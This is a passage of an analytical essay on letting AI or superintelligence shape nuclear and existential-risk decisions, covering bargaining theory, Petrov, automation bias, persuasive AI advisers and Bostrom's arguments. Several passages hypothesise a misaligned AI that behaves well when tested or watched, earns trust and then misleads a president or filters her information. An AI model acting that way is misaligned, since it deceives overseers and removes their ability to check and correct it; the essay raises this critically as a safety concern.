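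The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a less demanding proposal in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She suggests that rivals could use artificial general intelligence, by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, to jointly simulate how each might interpret the other's moves. Governments and companies would build their own versions but agree on common methods for testing them and reporting results. Kreps concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it is open while its rival keeps secrets, and that shared systems could lead both sides to make the same errors. Her proposal would probably help more when rivals misunderstand each other than when one is deliberately hiding something.

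The second obstacle is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose that one of the two states will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war. Its neighbour would then expect −$10 from fighting and might have to accept almost nothing, whereas it can expect $30 from fighting today. The rising state could promise to leave it $40 for good, but would have no reason to keep the promise once strong, so the neighbour may attack now. Fearon argues that this inability to commit, rather than the shift in power itself, makes preventive war rational.

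A trusted AI may be able to change most here. If both states gave a system the authority to carry out their agreement, for example by controlling certain weapons or releasing payments, the rising state could bind its future government. Both would have to believe that neither could seize or secretly alter the system, which would be hard to achieve. States can also use automated commitment for aggression, as Schwartz and Horowitz found with nuclear threats. The race to build superintelligence might create its own commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to that race and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence.

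Fearon thinks indivisible stakes are the weakest of the three explanations. States can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. In 1870, France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne, and nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates alternate. An AI could search through far more combinations of concessions than diplomats can. But Fearon observes that stakes are often indivisible because of domestic politics, and an AI's proposal would not help a leader whose public would reject it.

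### Bargaining through delegates

AI delegates might also be able to follow instructions that human negotiators could not. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if the parties can be sure of this without predicting how the delegates will play. Such predictions often matter. In an example from *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), someone can either let Alice and Bob play chicken or give them $5 each, and the better choice depends on how they would play.

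In a hypothetical dispute over an island, two states each send an AI delegate, which can press the claim or yield. Under ordinary instructions, war follows if both press. Under the changed instructions, the delegates must still choose as if war would follow, but the governments have bound themselves to close the island to both sides instead of fighting if both press. The table gives the payoff to A, then to B.

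| What the delegates do | Ordinary instructions | Changed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both press | −50, −50 (war) | −5, −5 (island closed) |
| A presses, B yields | 20, 0 | 20, 0 |
| A yields, B presses | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| Both yield | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

If the delegates choose the same way under both sets of instructions, both states gain when both delegates press, and neither state ever loses. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states the assumption behind this, which is roughly that delegates will play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure and neither contains an option that is always worse than another.

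The "as if" instruction is essential because, without it, making a clash milder could hurt both states. In one equilibrium of this game, both delegates choose at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between pressing and yielding. Under ordinary instructions, each presses one time in six, so war comes once in 36 disputes and each state's average payoff is about 8.3. If the delegates knew that a clash would cost only 5, each would press two times in three, they would clash in four disputes out of nine, and the average payoff would drop to 3.3. With the "as if" instruction, the average rises to about 9.6. Human envoys who knew the real stakes would find it very hard to behave as if they didn't.

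The scheme works only if each government can check the other's delegate and trust the other to close the island when the time comes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a version called renegotiation, in which programs move from a wasteful outcome to a better one only when the other side's program is built to do the same. This deals with a rival that has not joined the scheme. However, a government expecting a mild clash might choose a more aggressive delegate, which would bring back the problem the instruction was meant to solve. Quite simple programs could follow such instructions, so the main obstacle is a shortage of verification and trust rather than the lack of superintelligence.

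### Advice without authority

Many people who expect AI to be useful in a nuclear crisis do not want it to decide anything. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), for example, Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, proposes that the Pentagon use AI to map the sequences of moves by which a war might escalate. The system would combine profiles of Chinese leaders with estimates of their aims, forces and stake in the conflict. Commanders would use its output as one input among several.

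In an invented example from Peters, the United States considers destroying a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. An AI system estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. He argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

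The condition is hard to check because there is no record of similar cases to test a figure like 2% against. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay avoids part of this problem by dropping prediction as the goal. He wants AI to explore a wide range of possible escalation routes so that leaders can see which assumptions matter. That seems a safer use, although a president in a hurry might still treat the possible routes as a forecast.

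The advisory version also makes delegation harder to justify. If the same AI can advise a president, delegation is justified only if the AI judges better alone than the president does with its advice. It might, if people mostly override it when it is right, or if there is no time to consult anyone. But comparing the AI with an exhausted leader working alone makes delegation look better than it should.

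### Prediction and judgement

The estimates in Peters's example add up to a 12% chance of a nuclear response, but that forecast alone can't settle whether to strike. The decision also depends on how bad a government thinks a nuclear attack would be compared with defeat. Suppose, for simplicity, that the strike would turn certain defeat in the campaign into victory and bring no conventional reprisals. A government that thinks a nuclear attack would be five times as bad as defeat should go ahead, because 0.12 × 5 is 0.6, which is less than 1. A government that accepts the same forecast but thinks an attack would be ten times as bad should hold back, because 0.12 × 10 is 1.2.

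Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, base their argument on the distinction between prediction, which means filling in missing information from the data available, and judgement, which means deciding what the outcomes are worth. Machine learning has lowered the price of prediction. When the price of a good falls, people want more of what they use with it, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter, so cheaper prediction should make human judgement more valuable. They expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and worst in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgements are difficult. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, likewise expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but would not rely on it for judgement.

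Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can supply judgement in advance if they can say precisely which action should follow from which conditions. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a president would try to do this by choosing responses before a crisis. The proposal will fail in any crisis that nobody foresaw, and most serious crises have surprising features.

Much of this objection might not apply to a superintelligence. Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about systems that make statistical predictions, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at reasoning from sparse data. It might also predict judgements. If it knew a president well enough, it could estimate what she would choose after a month of calm reflection, which might be wiser than her choice after six minutes.

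Lindsay has since replied to this kind of claim in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He thinks there is almost no chance that a single system will exceed people in every kind of thinking, and he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn". He argues that goals, values and norms remain a human function because machines have no stake in the world and make no moral commitments. His forecast is open to dispute. His argument about caring also seems to me to prove less than he wants, because a system might apply a person's values accurately without caring about anything, much as a good translator can convey a speech she disagrees with.

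Even if a superintelligence could predict people's values perfectly, it would still be unclear whose values it should apply. The president's are the obvious choice because she holds the authority, but leaders may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, a reason for war that Fearon deliberately sets aside. A superintelligence that faithfully served such a leader would help her start wars that benefit her. It could apply the values of citizens instead, but they disagree with one another, and somebody would have to decide how to combine their views and how much weight to give to allies, future generations and people in the enemy's cities. A system that counted every life equally might be the best at making peace, but it would also be the hardest for a government to accept because it might refuse to put that government's own citizens first.

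## The case for leaving the decision to people

Letting a superintelligence decide might be wrong even if it judged crises better than any president. Supporters of human control argue that people catch errors machines miss, that somebody must answer for the result, and that only a legitimate authority may risk a nation's survival. Better AI would weaken the first argument but might not affect the other two.

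### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known person to have caught a machine's error. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. An alarm went off, and the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Tensions were high because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an attack.

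In The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), Petrov said he decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false. He had "a funny feeling", and ground radars showed no missiles. His superiors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He also knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the satellite system into service with flaws.

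The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30. The radars would therefore have detected real missiles about 15 minutes after the satellites did, long after Petrov had decided. He was relying mostly on what he knew about war and the system.

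Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues calculate that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. They call this a guess, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the following year to dedicate another satellite to watching the same fields from a different angle.

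Petrov told his superiors that the alert was false, but by his own account it had already gone to the general staff automatically. The general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would still have had to choose to retaliate, and nobody knows what they would have done. Popular accounts often go too far in suggesting that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war.

The incident shows that a warning system can fail in a way its designers did not foresee, and that a person with outside knowledge can notice. But one success can't show how often people catch such errors. Petrov's reasoning was partly a guess, since an attacker might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. And the computer he overruled was a simple program for separating signals from noise. A superintelligence could also infer that a real American attack would probably involve more than five missiles. Petrov supplied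 a second judgement that did not depend on the satellite, and a separate machine might one day do the same.

### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes the best-known argument about answerability. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who should be on trial instead:

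- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could err, and they can't predict what a machine that learns from experience will do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing artillery. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish an officer for the machine's choice.
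- The machine is a proper object of punishment only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously, which Sparrow doubts any machine will.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so using a weapon is wrong if nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they do.

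Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and doesn't supervise the drive is likewise responsible if the learner crashes. Himmelreich (2019) also rejects the claim that commanders have too little control to be responsible, and Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance.

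The critics are more convincing in the case of nuclear weapons. A president who gave an AI system launch authority would have made a momentous choice, and it would be odd to say that nobody was responsible for the result. The blank cheque is less persuasive, because no penalty could match millions of deaths and there might be no court left to impose one. Being answerable matters mainly beforehand, when it gives leaders a reason to be careful, including about what they delegate.

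Sparrow's argument also implies that a nuclear strike would be wrong even if a person ordered it, a conclusion most defenders of human launch authority would not want. He thinks weapons of mass destruction already violate the responsibility condition, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for which people die.

### Trusting and relying

Simpson and Müller judge weapons much as engineers judge bridges. A bridge has a "tolerance level", the reliability society requires of it after weighing the cost of building it, its benefits, the harm if it fails and who would suffer. If a properly built bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. A nuclear system would have to be extremely reliable, because an error could kill people abroad who gain nothing from the system and never agreed to the risk. Whether tests could show that a system was that reliable is a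 hard statistical question.

This is a standard for relying on a tool. Many philosophers distinguish reliance from trust, following Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. In one of her examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, which makes betrayal possible.

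Whether a superintelligence could be trusted depends on how often it would be right and on what it would be trying to do, especially once its overseers could no longer check. For a radar, only the first matters, because a radar has no motive to perform well in tests and badly in war. A superintelligence with goals of its own might have such a motive, so a good record would be weaker evidence than it is for a tool. People would also need evidence of alignment, meaning that the system pursues the goals its overseers intend even when nobody is watching.

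### Who has the right to decide

A reliable and well-meaning system might still have no right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund puts the objection to rule by experts as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know better than the patient whether an operation is wise, but still needs the patient's consent. A president's right to decide for the nation comes from an election and laws that limit her term and allow her removal.

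Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to machines. Roughly, he thinks an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. A superintelligence might pass this test easily. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and a nation's survival might be one of them.

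A legislature could also lawfully give a system some of its authority, as it does with central banks. The crucial question would be whether the legislature could take that authority back. If nobody could switch the system off, one generation of voters would have bound all later ones to its decision.

Present arrangements also lack much legitimacy. The US president can order a nuclear strike without a vote, and people in the target country have no say. Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that such power is incompatible with democracy. The argument from legitimacy is therefore strongest against permanent delegation to machines, and it also supports limits on presidents.

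### Whether governments would delegate at all

The dispute may not matter in practice if no government would hand the decision to an AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice, let alone order a nuclear strike. An elected leader who proposed handing over that decision would face a public outcry, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power.

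The article adds that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They need it to find moving targets in conventional war, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have already chosen. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for projects using AI in nuclear decisions.

This is good evidence about what leaders want in peacetime, but leaders have delegated launch authority before when they feared being killed or unreachable. President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies, and the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed the decision to an officer in a bunker. Both arrangements gave authority to people, but the same fear could lead a government to give it to a machine. A leader's pride would do little to prevent this if the machine took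 over only after the leader's death.

Competition could add to the pressure. Sparrow expects that once one state has weapons that can fight without human oversight, all the others will have a powerful incentive to follow. He was writing about battlefield weapons, and a state with missile submarines at sea can safely wait. But AI Frontiers itself warns that hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten, and that kind of pressure makes delegation attractive. Its forecast that no government is likely to delegate, even in the future, is plausible for the next few years but much harder to support beyond that.

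### When human control is only nominal

A government could keep launch authority and still lose much of its control over nuclear decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to his command's mission and help to interpret large amounts of data. Kimball worries that the resulting speed could weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and the plans behind them.

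One reason is automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to point out. They also followed its bad advice even when other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

The standard military example is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The system misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and three airmen died.

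The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the system's performance. According to MIT Technology Review, the board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned in training to trust the system. SpaceNews reports that the board thought too much autonomy had probably contributed to the shootdowns and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets.

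Automation bias is only part of the explanation, though. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The board also blamed poor identification systems and a failure to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. A crew that doubted the computer would have had little else to check. The case shows that people with the power to refuse may lack the training and information to use it. The crew might not have done better without automation, since a real missile would have left them very little time.

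The *Vincennes* crew reported a descent that the computer had not recorded, although the incident is sometimes cited as automation bias too. This undermines the assumption that people reliably correct machines, but it doesn't show that the machine would have been safe alone. Some later analysts suspect that the system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to another aircraft that was descending. If so, the computer had the right data but made it easy for the crew to look up the wrong aircraft.

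### Advisers that persuade

A superintelligent adviser could also argue for its recommendations, and current systems are already good at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Participants discussed a British policy proposal by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The researchers measured how far participants' agreement with the proposal moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a neutral chat.

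The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, its lead was 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace, about 50 words every 90 seconds. Without that limit, it averaged 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at telling when a persuader was making things up.

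The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, whereas a president would know her advisers and which one was a machine. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well. In the surveys five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But that decline would matter little in a nuclear crisis, because persuasion would have to last only until the president gave the order.

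Even an honest AI adviser that used no rhetorical tricks might in effect make the president's decisions. Suppose a president is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and her adviser on 99.9%, that they err independently, and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Only the adviser is right in 9.99% of cases (0.999 × 0.1), and only the president is right in 0.09% (0.001 × 0.9). So when they disagree, the adviser is right about 99% of the time, and a president who knew this would seldom have good reason to overrule it.

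She would have one if a mistaken launch were more than 111 times as bad as mistakenly holding fire (9.99 divided by 0.09), or if a real attack was very unlikely to begin with. But she would also need to know that the adviser's goals matched hers. A misaligned system could be right for years and then use the trust it had earned to mislead her a single time. It might also choose which intelligence she saw and which options she considered. According to AI Frontiers, leaders will probably not follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, but an adviser that made those choices would already have shaped that judgement.

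### What would make human control real

People need enough time to question what a machine tells them. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests that AI could give leaders longer to decide by analysing warning data faster. That works only if the armed forces don't use the saved minutes to act sooner. A state could gain much more time by giving up plans to launch on warning. Slowing an AI adviser to a human pace might make it less persuasive, but at one short message every 92 seconds, it could send only about four in the six minutes Reagan complained he would have to decide on a response.

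People also need information that the AI has not filtered. The extra Soviet satellite had a different view of the missile fields, so the same reflection could not cause a false reading on both satellites. A second AI system that used the same sensors and training data would offer much less protection. Agahi argues that safeguards should ensure AI supports human judgement instead of replacing it. That would mean letting officers see the raw readings as well as the system's conclusion.

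Training should prepare officers to disagree with the system. Exercises could include false recommendations, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. This would also measure how much control people have, because officers who approve nearly every false recommendation are not exercising any. As another safeguard, officers could record their own assessment before they see the system's.

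Finally, people need the authority to refuse, and protection when they use it. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov was under orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. Investigators later demanded to know why he hadn't written everything down, and he said he had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He believed they wanted a scapegoat. The Washington Post reports that he was neither punished nor rewarded, while Messmer says he received an official reprimand. Either outcome gave other officers little encouragement to hold back a warning they doubted.

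Senior officials could also have the power to refuse an order. The legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts proposed in 2018 that, before any first use of American nuclear weapons, the defence secretary should certify that the order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. A persuasive adviser would then have to convince three people, not just the president.

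## The case that superintelligence would remove other existential threats

Someone who would never let a machine decide on nuclear war might still want superintelligence to exist, because it could protect humanity from other catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the likely causes of sudden human extinction, but still argues for developing it early because it could reduce many of the other risks.

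### The order-of-arrival argument

Bostrom's main example is molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical way of building machines the size of bacteria. Such machines might be able to feed on organic matter and copy themselves, so a malicious person could destroy the biosphere by releasing some. Bostrom expected these machines to be much easier to build than a worldwide defence against them, so there would be a dangerous period before the defence was ready. A ban would be hard to enforce because the technology needs no rare isotopes or large factories, and a single breach might be fatal.

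Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. A superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period by designing the defences quickly, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he concluded that total risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

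The full argument has five premises:

1. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity can't escape its risks by waiting.
2. Other technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe will also arrive, and no ban on them will be watertight.
3. A superintelligence that works as intended would remove most of the danger from those technologies.
4. Those technologies would not make superintelligence much safer.
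5. Superintelligence is about as risky to build early as late.

Bostrom's 2003 paper does not state the fifth premise, but its conclusion depends on it. Let s be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, and n the chance that nanotechnology does if there is no superintelligence to defend against it. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is s. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is

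1 − (1 − s)(1 − n)

If the risk from superintelligence (s) is 10% and the risk from nanotechnology (n) is 20%, the total risk is 10% if superintelligence comes first and 28% if nanotechnology does. Superintelligence first is still the better order when s is much larger than n, but the advantage shrinks. With s at 90%, the totals are 90% and 92%. The argument therefore holds even if superintelligence is dangerous, provided that s is the same in both orders. In the first example, if developing superintelligence before nanotechnology meant a rushed project with a risk above 28%, it would be better to let nanotechnology come first.

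The same reasoning applies to biotechnology. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes Australian researchers who accidentally produced a mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice. It killed all the unvaccinated mice and half the vaccinated ones. A superintelligence might design vaccines and sensors against a similar virus that infects humans. The fourth premise is weaker here, though, because biotechnology might also raise human intelligence, for example through genetic selection. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the arguments in Bostrom's 2014 book, includes the claim that smarter people would be better at working out how to control a superintelligence.

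The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that which technology should come first depends on which would help with the other, not on which is more dangerous. AI with the right goals would help a great deal with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology might supply enormous computers that made AI easier to build but no easier to align, so s would be higher if nanotechnology came first. Yudkowsky expected AI to reduce global risk only if its designers got its goals right, and much of the chapter is about how hard that would be.

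Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor make a parallel claim in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They argue that superintelligence could either cause or prevent severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which might occur, for example, if a future civilisation ran vast numbers of simulated minds that can suffer. If they are right, a superintelligence that kept humanity alive might still be a disaster. They consider the risk of such suffering comparable in probability to the risk of extinction, though this is very hard to check, and argue that some work on AI safety would reduce both.

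### State risks and step risks

The order-of-arrival argument is about technologies that do not exist yet, but humanity already faces some dangers. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Asteroid impact is a state risk because an impact is more likely in the next century than in the next decade. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as creating the first superintelligence, and need not grow with the time the transition takes. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

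State risks are a reason to hurry, because they accumulate over time and a superintelligence that ended them would prevent more harm the earlier it arrived. If the yearly state risk is r, the risk over T years is 1 − (1 − r)^T. Over 50 years, this is about 5% if r is 0.1% and about 40% if r is 1%.

Waiting could also make superintelligence safer, however. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the trade-off: a delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but state risks accumulate in the meantime and other dangerous technologies may arrive. If the step risk of building superintelligence now is s, waiting a year lowers the total only if it reduces s by more than about

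r × (1 − s)

If s is 10% and r is 0.1%, a year's delay has to reduce the step risk by at least 0.09 percentage points. If r is 1%, the reduction has to be at least 0.9 points, which is a lot to expect from each year of research.

Natural hazards hardly affect this calculation. By Bostrom's 2002 figures, an asteroid or comet at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. Even if every such impact caused human extinction, the risk over 50 years would be only 1 in 10,000, and extinction would probably require a larger object. Nuclear war matters far more. Although man-made, it resembles a state risk because it could happen in any year in which large arsenals exist. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* nevertheless suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, since man-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. If so, state risks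 give little reason to hurry, and the case for early superintelligence depends mostly on which dangerous technology comes first.

Bostrom had become less keen on speed by 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on his book, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. So when he gave future generations full weight, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, since it would bring AI sooner. Speed looks better if only people alive today count, because many of them will die of old age without the medicine a superintelligence might invent. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to build superintelligence takes this narrower perspective.

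Kenzi Amodei objects in the same notes that the dangers before AI may be larger than Bostrom thinks. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space. Between a lifeless star system and such a civilisation, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past, known as the Great Filter. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it is probably something that destroys civilisations before they build a superintelligence, because astronomers would be able to see a superintelligence that took over and expanded. That would be a reason to build superintelligence sooner.

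This is weak evidence. The filter may be in the past, and Bostrom's 2002 paper lists several candidates, including the first molecules that could copy themselves and the evolution of sexual reproduction. A superintelligence could also destroy its makers without leaving their planet.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the state risk is 0.1% a year, each decade of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay would be worth it if it reduced the danger of superintelligence by more than it added, which seems plausible if alignment research goes well. At 1% a year, a decade would add nearly ten points, and the delay would be much harder to justify.

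### Who would do the protecting

A superintelligence might know how to prevent a catastrophe but lack the power to do it. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom considered a case in which some states refuse to control nanotechnology. He thought that other states should try persuasion first and use force as a last resort, even against a country that had attacked nobody. Several proposals would avoid this problem by giving one institution the power to act everywhere.

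The most general of these is what Bostrom calls a singleton. In a 2006 paper, he defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligence. A singleton would have no rivals and so no need for an arms race, and it could enforce a ban on a dangerous technology in every country.

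A singleton's mistakes might be permanent. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a repressive world government, and he notes that a small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals could create one. A singleton might therefore be an existential catastrophe itself, even if it prevented every other one.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something more limited in 2012, which he called an AI nanny. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large number of robots. Its tasks would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing the development of technologies that threatened its work. Goertzel would also build in several restraints:

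- It would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence.
- It would avoid actions that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
- It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

The nanny is meant to give humanity time to understand superintelligence before building it. However, the nanny would itself have to be aligned before anyone gave it that much power. This might be easier than aligning a superintelligence, but a mistake could still last for centuries. The restraint on unpopular actions might also prevent the nanny from working, since a large majority might well oppose the surveillance.

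Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) explains why anyone would accept so much control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological progress continues, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it becomes far better at policing individuals and governing the world. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade, neither of which would necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

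One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Normal policing would not be enough. Suppose that one person a year tries to destroy civilisation with such a weapon. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in a century is still 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, they would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

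Bostrom describes an extreme form of prevention in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings for signs of forbidden activity, and officers would step in when it found any. He does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or propose building the system straight away. The scheme would need a great deal of AI, because no police force could watch everybody, but it would not obviously need superintelligence. A superintelligence might do better by inventing defences that made the surveillance unnecessary, though nobody knows whether such defences exist for every dangerous technology.

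### The premises that carry the weight

The argument holds only if the superintelligence is aligned and arrives in time, people and rival states accept its protection, and the other threats persist because humans lack the intelligence to remove them.

In 2003, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence whose main goal was friendliness would stay friendly, because changing that goal would make the superintelligence less likely to achieve it. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with a harmful goal would keep that goal too. He also warned that the makers of a superintelligence might deliberately build it to serve only themselves.

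The philosopher Nicholas Agar is more optimistic. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he accepts that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to exterminate them, but doubts that AI research will produce one. He distinguishes problems that engineers can reasonably expect to solve, such as making a longer-lasting car battery, from those they can't, such as fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. He thinks AI control belongs in the first group because machines will learn to act in the world gradually. He expects the first AI agents to be clumsy, so if one forms a harmful goal, people will notice its failed attempts and can rewrite its code. He expects later agents to keep one another in check, as people do in a community.

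Agar concludes that the remaining danger is very improbable and should not delay the benefits he expects from AI, such as progress on cancer, climate change and poverty. He compares the choice to a morning jog, which briefly raises the risk of a heart attack but can be worth it for the long-term health benefits.

A jogger risks only one life, though, so the size of the probability matters much more here. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. A cure for cancer could outweigh that, since cancer kills about ten million people a year. At 1%, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Neither figure includes future generations.

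Agar's confidence that the probability is tiny depends on engineers seeing early failures, which they might not if a system learned to behave well whenever it was watched. He also says that many of the benefits come from AI that finds patterns in data rather than from conscious robots. That makes his argument a better case for continuing AI research than for building a superintelligence. A community of AIs that check one another would also lack a singleton's power to enforce a worldwide ban.

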